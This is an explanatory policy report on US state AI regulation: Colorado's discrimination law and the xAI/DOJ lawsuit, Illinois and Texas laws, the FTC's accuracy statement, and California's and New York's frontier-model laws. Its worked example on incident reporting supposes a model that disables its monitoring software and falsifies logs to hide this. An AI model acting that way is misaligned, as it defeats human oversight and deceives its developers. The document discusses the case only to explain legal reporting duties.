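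The ratio is 0.6 in both versions, so an employer can't use it to tell which version it is in. Past records may not settle the matter either, because an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. Someone has to examine where the training data came from and whether the model predicts what the job requires. Much of the paperwork in SB 24-205 is about these questions. Developers had to document how they examined the suitability of their data sources and possible biases.

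The act also does not prohibit every gap. In the order, as printed in the Federal Register, Trump quoted Colorado's definition as "differential treatment or impact" but left out the word just before it, "unlawful". If "unlawful" refers to what other discrimination laws already prohibit, which seems the most natural reading, an employer could keep the accurate model in the license example by showing that the job really needs the license. However, the act does not identify which other laws make an impact unlawful, so a company would have had to guess how the attorney general and the courts would read it.

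### The administration's case and the civil-rights reply

The administration's case is most persuasive on that uncertainty, because a law can push companies toward a result without ordering it. Under SB 24-205, a deployer had to review each system every year "to ensure" that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination, and to report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general. A cautious company with a ratio of 0.6 might find it much cheaper to adjust the model than to prove the gap was justified. The Justice Department predicts in its complaint, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

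According to MeriTalk, David Sacks made a related argument about developers, saying that the only way he could see for them to comply was to "build in a new DEI layer" (diversity, equity and inclusion) that stopped models from giving outputs with a disparate impact. A developer doesn't control its customers' hiring decisions, so it may see changing the model as the safest way to protect itself, and that change could affect customers outside Colorado.

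Sacks overstated what the act prohibits. In Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, he said it makes a disparate impact on a protected group illegal. His description omits the word "unlawful" and the reasonable care standard. A developer could also comply without altering outputs. It could earn the presumption of reasonable care by testing its system and telling customers about its limits, and none of the listed duties requires it to reach a particular ratio.

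The administration also objects to disparate impact in principle, whether or not it makes any model less accurate. In April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. National Review's *Draft EO Woke AI* (2025), the text of an unsigned draft order, argues that such liability encourages businesses "to consider race and engage in racial balancing", and that a law against discrimination therefore ends up requiring it. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Stefan Padfield* (2025) summarizes a commentary in which Padfield, of the conservative Free Enterprise Project, went further, arguing that disparate impact often requires institutions to alter outcomes until all groups are statistically equal.

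The hiring example supports the first version of this argument better than the second. An employer that moves six places between groups to meet a numerical target is balancing by group, and six people lose out as a result. But a ratio of 0.8 still leaves a gap between the groups, and the business-necessity defense can justify a much larger one, so disparate-impact law does not generally require equal results.

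Civil-rights advocates reply that the administration assumes, without proving it, that the model was right to begin with. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites NIST's tests of facial recognition, in which many algorithms wrongly matched photos of two different people 10 to 100 times more often for African American and Asian faces than for white faces. In database searches, African American women had the highest rate of false matches, and NIST warned that these could lead to false accusations.

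This is good evidence that a disparity can consist of false results. Two photos either show the same person or they don't, so testers can check each result, and closing the gap by reducing false matches makes the software more accurate. It is weaker evidence about hiring. The foundation mentions comparable patterns in hiring, lending and health care, but a difference in who gets hired is not in itself a difference in error rates. It might come from biased data, real differences between applicants, or both.

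Tech Policy Press' *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* replies instead that the order invents a conflict over truthful outputs to advance a wider attack on disparate impact. Executive Order 14281 makes this plausible because it states that goal outright and doesn't specifically concern false results. But the AI order's motive doesn't settle whether its claim about false results is true, and in the license example it could be.

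"Force" overstates what SB 24-205 would have done. The act could have pressured a cautious company into making an accurate model less accurate, but it could also have led a company to discover that its model was wrong. Nobody can say how often either would have happened, because Colorado replaced the act before any company had to comply. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate still repeated the phrase in the April 2026 press release, although the complaint the Justice Department filed that day relies only on equal protection.

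### Illinois and Texas

Illinois and Texas both have AI discrimination laws that took effect on January 1, 2026. The laws differ on whether a discriminatory effect alone is enough for a violation, the same question that divides the two sides over Colorado's law.

Illinois's *Public Act 103-0804*, usually known as HB 3773, amends the state's Human Rights Act to make it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" on the basis of a protected class. The ban covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, training, discipline, dismissal and the terms of employment. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class, and they must tell employees when they use AI for any of these purposes. The Illinois Department of Human Rights must write rules on how and when to give that notice.

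The law firm Mayer Brown, quoted in SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, read the words "has the effect of" as focusing on outcome rather than intent, which would prohibit disparate impact. The Illinois provision is much shorter than Colorado's act. It places no duties on developers and does not require bias audits, impact assessments or reports to the attorney general. But it is stricter in other ways. It can cover an employer with a single worker in the state for 20 weeks of the year, and Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, noted that its broad definition of AI has no specific exemptions. Workers can also bring complaints themselves under the Human Rights Act, whereas Colorado left enforcement entirely to its attorney general.

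The Illinois zip code rule is a test case for the order's phrase "truthful outputs". A zip code might help predict whether someone will stay in a job, perhaps because it reflects the length of the commute, but it may also indicate a good deal about race. An employer that stops using zip codes could lose some accuracy, which is the kind of loss the administration objects to. But Illinois prohibits zip codes only as a proxy for a protected class, and an employer could measure the commute directly.

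The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show that intent. Ackie, Flores and colleagues concluded in *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* that this eliminates disparate impact as a theory of discrimination under the act. That is right, but the words "by itself" still allow a disparity to help show intent when combined with other evidence, such as an email in which a manager asks for fewer applicants from group B.

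Even the Texas act's ban on intentional discrimination adds little. Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* pointed out that state law already prohibited such discrimination, with or without AI. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and only after giving a company 60 days to fix the problem. A company that doesn't faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one.

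In the hiring example, the ratio of 0.6 could be the main evidence in a complaint against an Illinois employer. In Texas, the same ratio would not prove a violation without further evidence that the employer meant to discriminate, so an employer there has little reason under this act to change its model or cut-off.

That makes Illinois a much likelier target than Texas. Its law relies on effects, which is what Trump objected to in Colorado's law. After the Justice Department joined the Colorado lawsuit, Barnes & Thornburg warned that states with disparate-impact rules should expect challenges. Law360's *Unique Aspects Of Texas' Approach To AI Regulation* described Texas's intent standard as a departure from Colorado's law that aligns with the Trump administration. The Texas act also overrides city and county rules on AI, which reduces the patchwork that Trump complained about. Governor Greg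 Abbott signaled that he would not fight federal limits on state AI rules. In a statement attached to the Texas Legislature's signed copy of the act, he instructed state agencies to protect federal funding if federal law ever barred states from enforcing such rules.

Although HB 3773 is a likelier target, it may not be an easy one. It has no exemption for increasing diversity, so half of the Justice Department's complaint against Colorado would not apply. The law also regulates what employers do with AI, and an employer can comply by choosing a different tool or not using one, without anyone altering a model's outputs. Federal employment law also bans unjustified disparate impact, so government lawyers would need to explain why Illinois may not prohibit what Congress already does.

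## The federal legal attack on Colorado's law

On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, SB 24-205. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9 to stop him from enforcing the law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* reported that the department had never before intervened in a case challenging state regulation of AI. On April 27, the court suspended enforcement at the parties' request.

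### From complaint to stay

xAI is a Nevada company based in Palo Alto, California, with no office in Colorado. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), it asked the court to declare SB 24-205 unconstitutional and to bar Weiser from enforcing it against xAI. The act was due to start on June 30, and xAI put the penalty at $20,000 per violation.

Weiser had to defend an act that he had criticized himself. Within a month of its signing in 2024, he and Governor Polis announced that they wanted to revise it, and in August 2025 he called it "really problematic". xAI quoted him in its complaint.

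He did not oppose the department's motion to join, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. Domenico explained in the order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces, that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case once the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. xAI had included an equal protection claim, and the Acting Attorney General had certified the case.

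Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the stay on April 27, on these terms:

- Weiser may not begin enforcement, or even open an investigation, over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction (an order blocking enforcement while the case proceeds).
- The same protection applies to any law that replaces or amends SB 24-205 in the 2026 legislative session.
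- xAI must file its request, with an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days after Colorado finally adopts rules under the law.
- All other deadlines are on hold until the court rules on the request.

The stay did not decide whether the act is constitutional. Because both sides wanted the pause, Chung did not have to consider whether the challenger was likely to win, as he would have for a preliminary injunction. He found that the pause would save the parties money, use the court's time efficiently, serve the public interest and not hurt anyone outside the case. Job applicants and borrowers who expected new rights on June 30 might disagree, but Weiser was the only person in the case who could have spoken for them.

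Unlike a simple pause, the stay also protects conduct based on when it occurred, so even if Weiser wins a ruling, he can't pursue a company for what it did in the meantime.

It is less clear which companies the order protects. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues at the law firm Jenner & Block, describes it as covering enforcement against xAI. The order has no such limit and directs Weiser not to initiate enforcement. Its wording counts for more than a law firm's summary, but another company would take some risk in relying on it because xAI sued only to protect itself.

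### xAI's four claims

xAI's complaint has six counts, which rest on four constitutional grounds.

**Free speech.** xAI argues that Grok's outputs are its own speech and that Colorado is forcing it to express the state's views on "racial justice in particular". In a separate count, it challenges the act's disclosure duties as compelled speech. xAI also argues that the act covers far too much. It gives the example of a judge who uses AI to make a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants with their law schools and grades. xAI says the act would cover the spreadsheet because it is "content" that the judge will use in hiring, even though the software did not evaluate any applicants.

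The spreadsheet is a good example of loose drafting. The larger claim is harder to accept, because the act did not cover most chatbot answers. A résumé score that an employer buys is a model output, but it does not much resemble xAI giving its opinion on racial justice.

**Interstate commerce.** Colorado defined a consumer as a Colorado resident, wherever that person is. xAI gives the example of a Colorado resident who visits an out-of-state clinic that uses Grok in a medical decision. xAI could then be liable in Colorado, even though neither it nor the clinic has an office there. xAI argues that the act therefore directly regulates out-of-state transactions, and that its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds any local benefit.

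**Vagueness.** A law violates due process if an ordinary person can't tell what it prohibits. xAI asks how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. It also asks whether one customer's complaint is a "credible report" of discrimination that a developer must pass on to the attorney general. These are fair questions, but xAI's objection that the act does not define "reasonable care" is much weaker, since courts have long applied that standard in negligence cases.

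**Equal protection.** xAI says that under the act it can either keep Grok "truth-seeking" and face compliance costs and possible penalties, or escape liability by building a version whose sole purpose is to increase diversity. This exaggerates the exemption, which covers only expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants.

### How the act is said to compel discrimination

The Justice Department took up only the last of these grounds. Cooper and colleagues divide its case into two arguments, that SB 24-205 "compels discrimination" and that it "authorizes discrimination".

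The Equal Protection Clause applies only to governments, so a private employer that picks applicants by race may violate a civil rights statute but not the clause. The Justice Department therefore has to show that Colorado is responsible for what private companies would do to their models.

The Justice Department's argument starts from the deployer's duties to monitor a system's results in use, assess the risk of unlawful differences between groups and take corrective action. The department says that some disparities are inevitable, and that companies must respond to them "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". A cautious company would adjust the system until the gaps disappeared, and the department says that such adjustments take race, sex or religion into account. The department attributes these adjustments to the state because the threat of liability produced them.

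If a court agrees that Colorado is making companies sort people by race, the state's law will be hard to defend. It would have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a measure narrowly tailored to that interest. The test for sex is somewhat easier to pass. xAI's complaint cites Supreme Court decisions that remedying discrimination in society at large is not a compelling interest, so a state needs evidence of specific discrimination. SB 24-205 contains no legislative findings.

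The argument is weakest where it assumes that an employer must close any gap it finds by choosing applicants by race. The employer in the earlier hiring example, with a ratio of 0.6, could instead lower the cut-off for everybody or repair a model that had learned from biased promotions. Either way, it would look at the results by race without choosing any applicant by race. An employer that could justify the gap might not have to change anything.

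xAI's complaint helps Colorado here, probably by accident. To show that the act had little local benefit, xAI wrote that Title VII, the Fair Housing Act and other federal statutes "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same fields. If that is right, companies were already under the pressure that the department describes, and Congress had put them there. A court that accepted the department's theory would then struggle to explain why Title VII's ban on unjustified disparate impact is constitutional. The administration might welcome that result, given Trump's 2025 order against disparate-impact liability, but a trial judge would probably be slow to reach it.

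The theory does have some support in Supreme Court precedent. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The department predicts very similar behavior from AI companies. The Court decided the case under Title VII and left open the constitutional question, which Justice Antonin Scalia warned it would have to answer sooner or later. In 2015, the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but cautioned that liability based on a statistical gap alone could push defendants toward quotas.

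The department's prediction therefore depended on how Colorado would enforce the act. It would have looked realistic if Weiser had treated every gap as a violation, but a company would have had much less reason to adjust anything by race if he had accepted business reasons for a gap, as courts do under Title VII. He had not adopted any rules when xAI sued, so the department was relying on a guess about how he would enforce the act.

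### How the act is said to authorize discrimination

The department has a stronger argument against the diversity exemption because it can cite the law's text. The department reads the exemption as allowing companies to discriminate intentionally.

Some precedent supports the idea that a state can violate equal protection by permitting private discrimination. In *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down an amendment to California's constitution that gave property owners a right to refuse to sell or rent to anyone they chose. The Court found that the amendment would involve the state in private racial discrimination.

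Colorado's exemption did much less than California's measure, which had put private discrimination beyond the reach of the state's other laws. The exemption only removed some conduct from one act's definition of algorithmic discrimination. An employer that advertised jobs by race could still have violated Title VII or the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. xAI itself quotes a provision of SB 24-205 that preserves a developer's ability to comply with other laws.

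The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the department's other argument, that the act required companies to rebalance their models by race. Legislators would need the exemption only if the act otherwise prohibited treating applicants differently by race to increase diversity. If it did, a company that rebalanced its model by race would have been breaking the act.

A win on this point might not have achieved much either, because a court that finds one exemption unconstitutional can sometimes strike it and leave the rest of the law in force. Companies would then have had the same duties with one fewer exemption.

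### What the department did not argue

Trump's order lists interstate commerce first among the grounds for a lawsuit, and most commentators expected it to matter, but the department did not use it. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the department's complaint doesn't mention the act's possible effects on other states, and that the department's press release doesn't mention the AI Litigation Task Force. Axios asked whether the case was part of the Task Force's work and got no immediate answer.

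The government probably didn't raise commerce claims because the 1964 statute let it intervene on equal protection grounds, and xAI was already arguing those claims about commerce.

Whether this was a Task Force case is less clear. The Justice Department's press release quoted Brett Shumate, who ran the Civil Division, and Harmeet Dhillon, who ran the Civil Rights Division. The Civil Division has members on the Task Force. The January memorandum does not list the Civil Rights Division, though the Attorney General may add members. Dhillon objected to companies having to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", while Shumate objected to false results and threats to national security. The lawsuit fits the order's policy either way, but it isn't evidence that the Task Force, as a group, had begun to sue states.

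### Colorado replaces the act

Colorado legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, a week after the department joined the case. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the new act as following months of legal and political pressure. The lawsuit may well have helped to produce the lopsided vote, but the state's leaders already wanted to change the law. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who introduced both acts, had been promising changes since June 2024. Any bill also had to move quickly, with or without the lawsuit, because the legislative session ended in the second week of May.

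The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removes nearly everything that the Justice Department attacked:

| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
| Impact assessments and risk programs | Required of most deployers | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | None |
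| Developer's information for deployers | Training data, limitations, bias testing | Intended uses, categories of training data, limitations, instructions for use |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After a decision against someone | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable |
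| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |

The new act also no longer covers some of xAI's examples. It excludes tools used only to summarize or organize information for human review, such as the judge's spreadsheet. Advertising no longer counts as a consequential decision. The act doesn't cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for such decisions and its use policy prohibits them.

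That last exclusion could exempt the consumer version of Grok from the law. It would help xAI less with its business customers, because xAI told the court that some of them already use Grok to make consequential decisions.

The act now addresses discrimination mainly in a section on liability. Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws still apply to decisions that involve AI. When someone sues under those laws, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used its system as intended and the system materially influenced the decision. The act also voids contract terms that require the other party to cover a company's liability for its own discrimination, which is why the law firm Holland & Knight told companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

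### What is left of the lawsuit

The case was still open on November 16, 2026, and no judge had ruled on the merits. xAI had not filed its request for a preliminary injunction or an amended complaint. Its 28-day filing period starts only when Colorado adopts final rules. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* shows that Weiser filed draft rules on August 11 and took comments until at least October 26. SB 26-189 requires him to adopt the rules by January 1, 2027. If he adopts them that day, xAI will have until January 29 to file.

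The new act would then take effect before a judge had seen xAI's request. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the lawsuit could delay the start date. The stay does not change that date, but it prevents the only official who can enforce the new duties from doing so. It does not bind private plaintiffs, so a rejected applicant could still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws.

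(Enforcement was never likely to be heavy at first. Legislators gave Weiser's department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming that it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.)

Colorado's new act drops most of what the Justice Department was challenging, because it has neither the duty to prevent disparate impact nor the exemption for diversity that the department's complaint is about. A federal court normally won't rule on a repealed provision unless someone still has a live dispute over it.

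xAI has more left to argue. It could still challenge the documents that developers must give deployers, as well as the act's application to companies outside Colorado. It could also attack the phrase "materially influence", which decides whether the act covers a system at all. Colorado defines the phrase partly as being a "non-de minimis" factor in a decision, which is not much clearer, though Weiser may clarify it by rule. If xAI drops its equal protection claim, the department would also lose the kind of claim that let it into the case.

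### The Federal Trade Commission's deception theory

On July 1, 2026, less than two months after Polis signed the replacement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed its policy statement on altered AI outputs. It voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments. The statement targets Colorado's law on a different legal basis, section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC quotes AI companies' marketing to show that they present their products as giving the best and most reliable answer possible within technical and resource limits. The argument is that customers reasonably believe this, so if a company steers its model toward some other goal without telling them, they are not getting what they think they are.

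Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the other goals include ideological agendas. A company that builds a weak model and describes it honestly would face little risk under this theory. The FTC is concerned with a company that knows the better answer and deliberately avoids it.

The theory is fairly ordinary so far. A company that sold a hiring tool as neutral while secretly making it favor one group would be misleading its customers, whatever its reasons.

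The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also says that steering an AI system's outputs can be deceptive even when a company does it to comply with a state law "such as Colorado's recently revised Artificial Intelligence Act". McDonald Hopkins' *The FTC wants your AI to tell the truth* explains that, in the FTC's view, a state law that effectively requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with section 5, and federal law displaces it to the extent of the conflict.

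The FTC undermines this last step in its own answer for worried companies, where it accepts that a company may be able to avoid deception by truthfully stating its model's aims. A hiring-software company could adjust its scores, tell every employer what it had done and why, and so comply with both Colorado's law and section 5, which would remove most of the conflict. The FTC would have to show that Colorado prevents companies from making such a disclosure, or that no disclosure would be enough to avoid deception.

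Colorado does nearly the opposite. Under SB 26-189, developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, its known limitations and the kinds of data that went into it. SB 24-205 went further and required developers to explain publicly how they managed the risk of discrimination. An employer that had read such an explanation would have little basis for claiming that the developer had hidden how it managed that risk.

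The FTC's example also doesn't fit Colorado's revised act. McDonald Hopkins says the FTC is worried that companies will suppress accuracy to avoid disparate-impact liability under the act. That worry would be reasonable about the 2024 version, but the revised act has no duty to prevent disparate impact and doesn't require developers to change outputs. The remaining pressure to avoid disparate impact comes from the older discrimination laws the act refers to, which apply to employers and landlords whether or not they use AI.

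Critics of the FTC's statement responded quickly. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations urged the agency to withdraw it. The ACLU (2026) filed a comment, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed one jointly. EPIC, a Washington privacy group, responded in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026).

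The state attorneys general object that the FTC wrongly treats a model's original outputs as neutral and reliable. Their objection is about what "accuracy" means. In the earlier example of the model trained on biased promotions, a developer that corrected the scores would be replacing the model's original answer with a better one. The FTC can call that deceptive only if customers wanted the original answer, and an employer trying to hire good workers presumably didn't.

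Comments closed on July 31. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) then listed the statement as still a proposal, with the FTC processing the comments. Adopting it would not by itself displace Colorado's law. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* says the FTC framed it as guidance, not a rule, so a judge would still have to find that section 5 itself conflicts with Colorado's law.

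## Frontier-model laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act aim to reduce the risk of disasters, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, by regulating the companies that train the largest AI models. Colorado's act instead dealt with automated decisions about individuals.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026. The privacy association IAPP writes that the two states had differed markedly on definitions, obligations and penalties, but that the amendment brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". Much of the 2025 criticism of the RAISE Act is therefore about provisions that New York has since replaced.

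The amendment probably also explains why secondary sources disagree about when the RAISE Act takes effect. The original bill would have taken effect 90 days after it became law, in March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), changes the effective date to January 1, 2027. The official code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives the same date. In early December 2026, only California's law was in force.

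### What the two laws require

The two laws have nearly identical definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 116 days to perform that many. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

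Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

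A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects. New York's law requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company could write one framework to New York's standard and use it in both states.

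Both states let the company set its own risk thresholds. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, describing its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A system card, the technical document that leading labs already publish with new models, satisfies this duty if it contains the required information. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

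The laws differ mainly in how the states administer and enforce them:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
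| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Registration | None | Every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |

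California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee proves that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

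New York has a registration system instead. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York's office may also add reporting or publication duties by rule. California officials, however, can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

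Both laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but only large developers can be penalized for failing to do so, so a start-up that trains a frontier model on borrowed money would not be fined.

### A worked example: one incident, two reports

Suppose a Texas company with $2 billion in revenue last year sells access to a frontier model to customers in California and New York but has no office in either state. It has published its framework and registered in New York.

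At 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, an engineer discovers that a model doing routine coding work inside the company has disabled the software that monitors it and written false log entries to hide this. Nobody was running a test designed to provoke such behavior. The company concludes that the model's behavior shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The California and New York laws both count a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring as a critical safety incident in certain circumstances. This is the only kind of incident that a company must report before anyone has been harmed. The other kinds involve an actual catastrophe, or a death or injury resulting from a loss of control of the model or from tampering with or theft of its weights.

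The company must file two reports:

- **New York:** with the new office in the Department of Financial Services, by 9 a.m. on Thursday, February 4.
- **California:** with the Office of Emergency Services, by Tuesday, February 16.

Both states ask for the same information: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. If the company had found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws would also have required it to alert the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and one call could probably have satisfied both.

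A company used to California's law could easily miss New York's deadline if it investigates slowly. If it suspects the model on Monday but doesn't confirm what happened until Friday, it could argue that California's 15 days, which run from "discovering" the incident, began on Friday. New York's 72 hours may have started on Monday if the logs already gave the company a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. In that case, the deadline passed on Thursday, before the company had finished investigating.

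For this incident, the "patchwork" of state laws means the company must file a short report twice and meet New York's deadline, which is 12 days earlier than California's. It can avoid most of the difficulty by filing both reports by New York's deadline. It also has to register, pay New York's fee and send its regular risk summaries to two offices. None of this is a heavy burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

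The burden could grow as other states pass similar laws. Illinois enacted a third frontier law in July 2026, and it also takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to KPMG, it requires large developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits, which would cost far more than a second incident report. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

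So far, the states have mostly copied each other's definitions. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, thought the laws of California, New York and Illinois looked intentionally coordinated. Sharing reports could further reduce duplication. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggested that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

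### Why the laws looked inconsistent with the national policy

A large developer typically trains one model for the whole country and can't realistically train another for California. Everyone else also reads the same framework it publishes for California. Representatives Evans and Langworthy objected to the RAISE Act on these grounds in their February letter, saying it made New York a national regulator.

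The text of the RAISE Act is narrower than that of SB 53. The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. SB 53 has no such limit, and its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention California. Read literally, SB 53 could apply to a company that had never done business in California, though a court would probably require some connection with the state.

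The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom's signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states. This helps critics who say that a few states are setting national policy, but it weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, because states that adopt the blueprint end up with similar laws. The courts would have to decide how much the Constitution lets a state affect business outside its borders.

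The conflict with the White House's March 2026 framework is more direct, because the White House wants states not to regulate AI development at all. Several duties in both laws apply before the public can use a model. For example, a large company that trained a frontier model and never released it would still need its own framework covering the security of the model's weights and the risks of internal use. New York's registration rule also uses the word "develop".

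Industry groups had argued that the laws were burdensome. In Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said SB 53 would create an "overly prescriptive and burdensome framework" and might stifle the development of frontier models. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged Hochul to veto New York's bill. CCIA, another technology trade group, warned against measures that would "propel innovation elsewhere".

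A law that lets each company choose its own safety thresholds hardly seems "overly prescriptive." The prediction about stifling development also looks doubtful, because OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in 2026, while SB 53 was in force, and other companies kept training frontier models. Lekas was more persuasive in calling the disclosure and reporting duties vague. For example, neither state defines a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, although a company may have only 72 hours to decide whether it has seen one.

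### The case that they were weak targets

The laws are mostly disclosure laws, as their defenders say. Neither lets a state official block the release of a model for being too dangerous. However, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which makes voluntary promises enforceable. California's ban on retaliation and New York's registration rule also go beyond disclosure.

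A company can limit its exposure by promising less. If it commits in its framework to testing for biological weapons risks before every release, skipping a test could cost it $1 million. If it promises only to consider testing, the attorney general would have a much harder case. Public criticism may discourage vague promises, since anyone can read the framework and compare it with competitors' frameworks.

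AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI is a center-right think tank that usually favors light regulation, so this is evidence that people who are wary of regulation can still accept these laws. The laws could still be challenged in court on free-speech grounds.

The claim that developers accepted the laws is partly true. Legislators in both states found that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53 in the summer of 2026. OpenAI doesn't speak for smaller developers or the trade groups, and a company's consent can't make an unconstitutional law valid. But the Justice Department would find it awkward to describe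 SB 53 as crushing when one of the companies the law regulates most heavily had asked for stricter rules.

Another common defense is that a company can satisfy SB 53 by meeting a federal standard instead. The law does provide for this, but with conditions that make the provision much narrower than it sounds:

- It covers only incident reporting. The company would still need a framework, transparency reports and regular risk summaries.
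- The Office of Emergency Services must first adopt a regulation that designates the federal standard.
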